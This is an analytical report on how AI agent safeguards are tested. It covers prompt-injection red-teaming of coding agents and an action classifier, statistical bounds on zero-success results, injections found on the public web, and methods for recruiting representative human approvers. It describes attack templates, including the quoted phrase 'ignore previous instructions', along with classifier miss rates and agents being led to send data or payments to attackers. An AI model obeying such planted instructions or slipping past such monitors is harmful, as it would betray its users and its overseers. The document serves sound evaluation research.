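Some tests fall between fixed and adaptive. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. Adding probes that scan incoming material for planted instructions reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. The attacker had an advantage because it had practised on these scenarios, but its practice was against earlier models, which favoured Opus 5.

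Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test because real attackers typically don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. This fairly describes someone who plants text on a web page and waits, but it applies less well to a determined attacker, who can subscribe to the same coding agent and practise on it in private. They still wouldn't know what was in the victim's files, but they would have an attack that had already worked on the same product.

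### Apollo Research's attacks on the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot, the results of which Anthropic published in August 2026. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would have stopped them. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

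Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If it had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, it would now miss about 8% of them (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unseen attacks. However, Anthropic published no false-block rate alongside these figures, so the classifier may be catching more attacks simply because it blocks more of everything.

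Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher, because malice can make an action easier to catch. When an agent sends passwords to a stranger, nothing in the user's request seems to allow it, whereas a vague request can seem to authorise an honest mistake.

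Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' real cases of overreach had a miss rate of 17%, higher than either of Apollo's figures. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier test was small and the classifier changed between the two tests. Still, a safeguard that resists experts will not necessarily work well with ordinary users.

Skilled attackers are poor stand-ins for confused or careless users because they set out to cause a specific harm. A confused user intends no harm but may cause it by leaving out a limit that seemed obvious. A careless user may have turned the safeguard off, whereas a red team hired to test a classifier will make sure it is running. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) mentions a question relevant to both problems, which is what it means for a user to authorise an action. It suggests that systems like auto mode need to get better at obtaining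 informed consent without interrupting tasks that may run for days.

### No successes in 720 attempts

For the second evaluation, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against whole agents. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

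Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 720 attempts are independent, the bound is 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario may be nearly the same attempt repeated. If each scenario gives the same outcome on every run, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound is 4.1%.

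The true number probably lies between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). By a standard approximation, the test is equivalent to 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent attempts.

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
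| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes gives no information about ρ, but Anthropic's other tests suggest that it is above zero. In a test with attacks from Gray Swan's contests, a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. The automated attacker's successes against Opus 5 were also concentrated in certain scenarios. About 45 of its 8,000 attempts succeeded, and they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if each attempt had the same independent chance.

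Even the 4.1% bound is too low if the 72 scenarios repeat a smaller number of ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If the 72 scenarios contained only 20 distinct ideas, and the outcome depended entirely on the idea, the bound would be about 14%. Testing three Claude models does little to lower the bound, because all three faced the same scenarios.

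The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks, in Anthropic's own test of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate.

### How much of the zero was due to auto mode

The Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

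The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding agent, 137 attempts (19.03%) succeeded with full access and 42 (5.83%) with automatic review, so automatic review cut successful attacks by about 69%. The comparison might be different now, because OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. This makes the zero result less impressive, because attacks that beat a weaker model often fail against a stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks they had collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models in their contest, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. The Codex results show that the Trajectory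 Labs attacks could work, but a determined attacker would optimise against the current model with auto mode switched on, and nobody in the test had done so.

Both upper bounds apply only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios, so neither covers attacks of a new kind. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode later in August 2026 that works 80% of the time. This does not contradict the zero result. If one in 20 of the attacks that agents meet were of this kind and all the others failed, the overall success rate would be 4%. But an attacker who knew about the new attack would use it every time, and would succeed in 80% of attempts until Anthropic blocked it.

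### Injections on the public web

Researchers have begun to measure the attacks that agents encounter outside tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and two co-authors, 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. In their main source, a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

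The people who wrote these injections had little in common with the contestants. Their most common template was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Other writers tried to protect a site's content, detect AI visitors or improve somebody's reputation. The researchers confirmed 15,387 injections across all their sources, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so most of the writers presumably copied someone else's text.

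The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models obeyed them at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. These rates resemble the contest's range of 0.5% to 8.5% only by coincidence, because returning random numbers is a much smaller lapse than secretly emailing a stranger the user's files.

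An agent that reads 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across an injection roughly once every four months. If it obeyed 1.1% of the injections it met, it would obey one about every 31 years, or about every four years at a rate of 8%. Most of the instructions it obeyed would do no serious damage.

This estimate could be far too low. Agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker will put an injection where agents are likely to go. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media. A search for known phrases will mostly find unskilled attackers, because a skilled one has good reason to avoid a phrase as recognisable as "ignore previous instructions". So the web searches probably under-represent the expert attackers who are over-represented in the contests.

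Google's own search of Common Crawl had similar results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and mostly seemed to be experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so the growth may be from a very small base.

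More recent reports describe attackers with clearer financial motives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for attacking agents. Neither report shows that such attacks are common, but tools could make a typical attacker much more dangerous by letting people use attacks they couldn't invent. In Gray Swan's contest, a skilled contestant devised a family of attacks that anyone with a copy could use. With only small changes of wording, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, including four from a pilot round.

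## How to measure and correct the gap

Testers can reduce inflation by recruiting people who resemble the eventual users or by adjusting the result afterwards. Recruitment matters more, because no adjustment can supply results for people who never took part.

### Recruiting the people who will use it

Medical device makers follow unusually explicit rules for recruiting test participants, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). In these tests, participants carry out realistic tasks with the finished device while observers record their mistakes.

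Participants should represent the people who will use the device. FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct group of users. It counts groups as distinct if their tasks differ or if their characteristics would affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients are distinct groups, and so are installers and everyday users. The maker's employees should not take part unless all the users will be employees, as with specialised service staff.

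Training and practice should also match ordinary use. If most users will get no training, participants should get none. If participants are trained, they should have time to forget some of the training before the test. One attempt is enough for a defibrillator sold to the public, but participants may try a device several times if its users normally learn through practice. A test of permission prompts should likewise treat developers and office workers as separate groups, leave out the company's own engineers, and last long enough for people to get used to the prompts.

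The FDA revised its guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the agency updated definitions, shortened the documentation section and deleted a report template. None of these changes affects the rules on participants.

A test with 15 people can reveal common mistakes but is too small to measure a rate precisely. If one user in five would make a particular mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 participants is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. If two of the 15 refused a dangerous command, the catch rate would be 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%. Measuring a rate of that size to within five percentage points takes about 180 people per group.

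Actual-use studies of non-prescription drugs come closer to ordinary use. A company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter must find out how people will choose and use it without a doctor. In a typical study, researchers show the packaged drug to people who might want it and let them decide from the label whether it is right for them. Buyers take it home and use it unsupervised, and the researchers later compare what they did with the instructions. The researchers exclude as few people as possible at the start because they need to know how many would wrongly choose the drug. If someone makes a dangerous choice, the researchers can record it and then stop that person from taking the drug. But participants still know that researchers are tracking them, and their diaries may be inaccurate.

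In an actual-use study of a coding agent, new users would get the product as sold and choose their own settings and projects, so the study would measure careless configuration as well as careless approval. Researchers could also borrow the FDA's category of "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. If a developer approved a bad command and interrupted it a second later, that would count as a close call, but a tally of approvals would record it only as a miss.

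### Testing in stages

A test with ordinary users doesn't show what result an expert or an attacker would get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore tests each application in three ways in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In model testing, an engineer typically runs a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for everyday purposes. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that developers would find it hard to prepare for the varied prompts of thousands of field testers.

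*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan trips. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analyses one application for each task, using ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and labels from expert annotators. NIST (2025) published the scores, which run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

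| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than field testing did, but made the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that meal planner users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests.

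Problems that field testers missed cannot explain much of the meal planner's gap, because the annotators also found less risk in the field testers' conversations. On the five questions that annotators answered at both stages, the meal planner's average risk score was 6.3 in model testing and 2.8 in field testing. The prompts are a more likely cause. There were only eight for this task, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

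The television guide's high field score is also misleading. It came mostly from the testers' own ratings of helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which were typically at the midpoint of the scale and are therefore weak evidence of risk. On the annotators' five shared questions, red teaming produced higher scores than field testing for all three applications, as we would expect if the red teaming was effective.

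NIST takes the highest of the three stage scores as the overall score. This is a cautious way to look for problems but a poor forecast of ordinary use, because eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall result. The field scores are also imperfect forecasts, because NIST told the field testers to "suppose" they wanted to plan a meal, and they didn't have to eat what they planned. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models, because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

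The pilot tested chatbots, so it provides a method for testing agents but no results for them. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments and explicitly includes agents. Companies don't need to pass these assessments to sell a product, and ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out.

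### Reweighting the result

If a test includes every important group but in the wrong proportions, testers can correct the average. They measure the result r(g) for each group g, then weight it by that group's share p(g) of the population of use:

expected result in use = sum over all groups of p(g) × r(g)

The groups can be types of people or types of conditions. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose that, in ordinary use, 30% of dangerous prompts come early and 70% come after 50 prompts. The expected catch rate is then

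0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 5% = 8.6%

The study's overall figure was 13.6%, which under these assumptions is inflated by five percentage points. If only three-quarters of dangerous commands produced a prompt, users would catch about 6.5% of all dangerous commands.

The 30% and 70% shares are invented. If half of the dangerous prompts came early and half late, the catch rate would be 11%. But a weighted average of 17% and 5% always falls between the two, so no mix of early and late prompts would bring the testers' catch rate near the classifier's 89%.

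The weights must be shares of dangerous prompts, which may differ from shares of all prompts. For example, an agent may do its riskiest work at the end of a session, when it deploys the code. A company can easily count the prompts in its logs, but somebody has to judge which were dangerous.

Reweighting can also make a result less precise, because it may give a large weight to a small group. Anthropic did not publish how many testers were in each group. If only 50 of the 1,053 had seen the command after 50 or more prompts, the 95% interval around the 8.6% would run from about 4% to 13%. Adding more characteristics makes the groups smaller. Two session lengths, three levels of experience and four kinds of command make 24 groups, averaging 44 testers each.

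Experience is a good way to group participants. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. It is hard to tell from this whether experienced users catch more dangerous actions overall, so they are worth measuring separately.

### What reweighting cannot repair

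Reweighting cannot provide a result for a group that the test left out. None of Anthropic's testers were guarding their own projects, so no choice of weights can show how well such people do. Analysts can only calculate a range for the overall catch rate. If the missing group accounts for 20% of dangerous prompts and other people catch 8.6% of the rest, the overall rate must lie between 6.9%, if the missing group catches nothing, and 26.9%, if it catches everything.

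Differences between people in the same group can also make the estimate wrong. If the testers who reached 50 prompts clicked unusually fast, the 5% figure is too low for a developer who reaches 50 by working all afternoon, and giving that figure a weight of 70% makes the estimate worse.

Reweighting also does not remove the effect of test conditions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which people decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays, roughly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The threats differed, and the players may have been more skilled, but the players also knew the game was about spotting threats. Reweighting their results by age or experience would not change the fact that they were looking for threats.

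### Counting operators as well as trials

A large number of trials can conceal a small number of operators. Suppose that people who approve an agent's actions catch 30% of dangerous commands on average, but that their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If k people each judge m commands, the variance of the test average is

(variance between people) / k + (average variance within a person) / (k × m)

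Here the variance between people is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the average variance within a person is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.0225 = 0.1875. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for four designs.

| People | Commands each | Total commands | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±10 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

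Having the same ten people judge ten times as many commands barely makes the estimate more precise. An analyst who treated the first design as 1,000 independent decisions would report a margin of error of three percentage points instead of ten.

A small group of scorers can also skew a test's results. In the ARIA pilot, four annotators made all 964 risk assessments. If one of them was unusually strict, collecting another thousand assessments from the same four would not have corrected that bias.

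Anthropic's study showed one command to each of 1,053 people, which is the most efficient design for estimating an average but cannot measure how much people differ. To find out whether everybody catches about 14% of commands or a few people catch nearly all of them, testers would need to show each person at least two, and seeing the first might make people more alert to the next.

The same arithmetic applies to attackers and configurations. A test that runs 10,000 commands under one set of permission rules has a sample of one configuration. Testers should therefore draw operators and settings from the range found in ordinary use, and publish how much results varied between them.

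### What a safeguard report should state

Companies vary widely in what they disclose about their tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of red-teaming, and proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises. For agent safeguards, the most useful questions are about the people and settings that could have changed the result. The table applies these questions to Anthropic's tester study, using the company's own account.

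| What to report | Anthropic's tester study |
|---|---|
| Who approved actions | 1,053 paid testers, with no breakdown by software experience |
| Who configured the agent | No details, beyond a purpose-built test environment |
| Who attacked it | Nobody; the vendor changed the text of one prompt |
| How each was recruited and paid | Through a research vendor; no pay rate |
| Who or what was excluded | No details |
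| Which settings were used | No details of permission rules |
| Results by group | Early and late in a session; no group sizes |

Readers can't reweight the 13.6% for their own staff because of these gaps, though the gaps don't make the figure wrong. A report should also give the false-block rate beside the miss rate.

Researchers should report how they recruited participants, as well as the participants' job title. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise whose organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Readers who knew only that "red teamers" had tested the products would not know how strongly the organisers had selected for skill.

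Even a short report can state clearly who did the testing. The *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, states that five NORC employees, including some without a technical background, tested a health assistant for people who care for older adults. The FDA's rule would exclude them from a validation test of a device. They were a reasonable choice for finding faults before real participants used the assistant, and the disclosure lets readers see that five employees can't represent its users.

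### Planting false dangers in real work

The most direct way to measure how ordinary approvers respond to danger is to show them a false one while they work on their own projects. The company would change only the displayed text, as in Anthropic's study. Each person would have their usual settings and workload, and something to lose. Many employers already run similar tests with fake phishing emails.

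A company could run this test with few interruptions. If the catch rate is about 10%, measuring it to within two percentage points would take about 860 people, each seeing one planted prompt. At a minute per person, including an explanation afterwards, that is about 14 hours of users' time. Measuring ten groups separately with the same precision would take about 140 hours.

Alarming people is a more serious risk than wasting their time. A developer who believes that an agent is about to delete a production database may shut down a working system or wake a colleague. Someone who approves the command and sees no damage may come to think that approving such commands is harmless. The company should reveal the test as soon as the person answers, then show them the real command so they can continue working. It should also avoid planting test prompts during emergencies or changes to live systems,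 even though that leaves out some of the conditions it most wants to measure.

Consent is harder to handle, because a warning just before the test would make people more careful, and secret tests would be hard to defend to users who pay for an honest account of what their agent is doing. A reasonable compromise is to ask for general consent months in advance and let people withdraw at any time. But those who agree may be more careful than those who refuse, which brings back the selection that the test was meant to avoid. The company can at least check for this by comparing the two groups' ordinary approval rates and settings. Employees may also not feel free to refuse their employer, and may fear punishment for a wrong answer. Publishing only group results and withholding individual ones from managers would reduce that fear.

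Repeated tests could also change users' behaviour. Users who expect planted prompts may read every prompt more carefully. That would improve safety, but it would make the results unrepresentative of companies that don't run such tests. Users may instead assume that any alarming command is fake and approve it. A company could check for either effect by showing planted prompts much less often to a randomly chosen group.

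Testing an action classifier requires none of this deception. A company can send the classifier a dangerous action in the background, with the context of a real session, and record its decision without showing the user anything. The company would still need permission to use the session's data. Representative tests are so much easier to run on classifiers than on human approvers that there is less excuse for testing a classifier only on employees' sessions.

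### Keeping the expert tests

Expert tests are still worth running because they can show what a safeguard does at its best. Suppose that ordinary users catch 10% of dangerous commands with a permission prompt. If attentive experts catch 90% with the same prompt, the prompt contains enough information, and the company should work on users' attention, their training or the number of prompts they see. If the experts also catch only 10%, the prompt itself is probably inadequate, and telling users to be more careful won't help much.

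Experts can also find failures that ordinary use would reveal too late. If a flaw appears once in a million tasks, a field test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including it, whereas a red team that understands the system may find it in a week. The FDA also wants device tests to cover rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, even though a representative sample of everyday use might contain none. A company could report results for experts and ordinary users side by side, with the same measure and settings, so buyers can see how much of the protection depends on who is using the agent.
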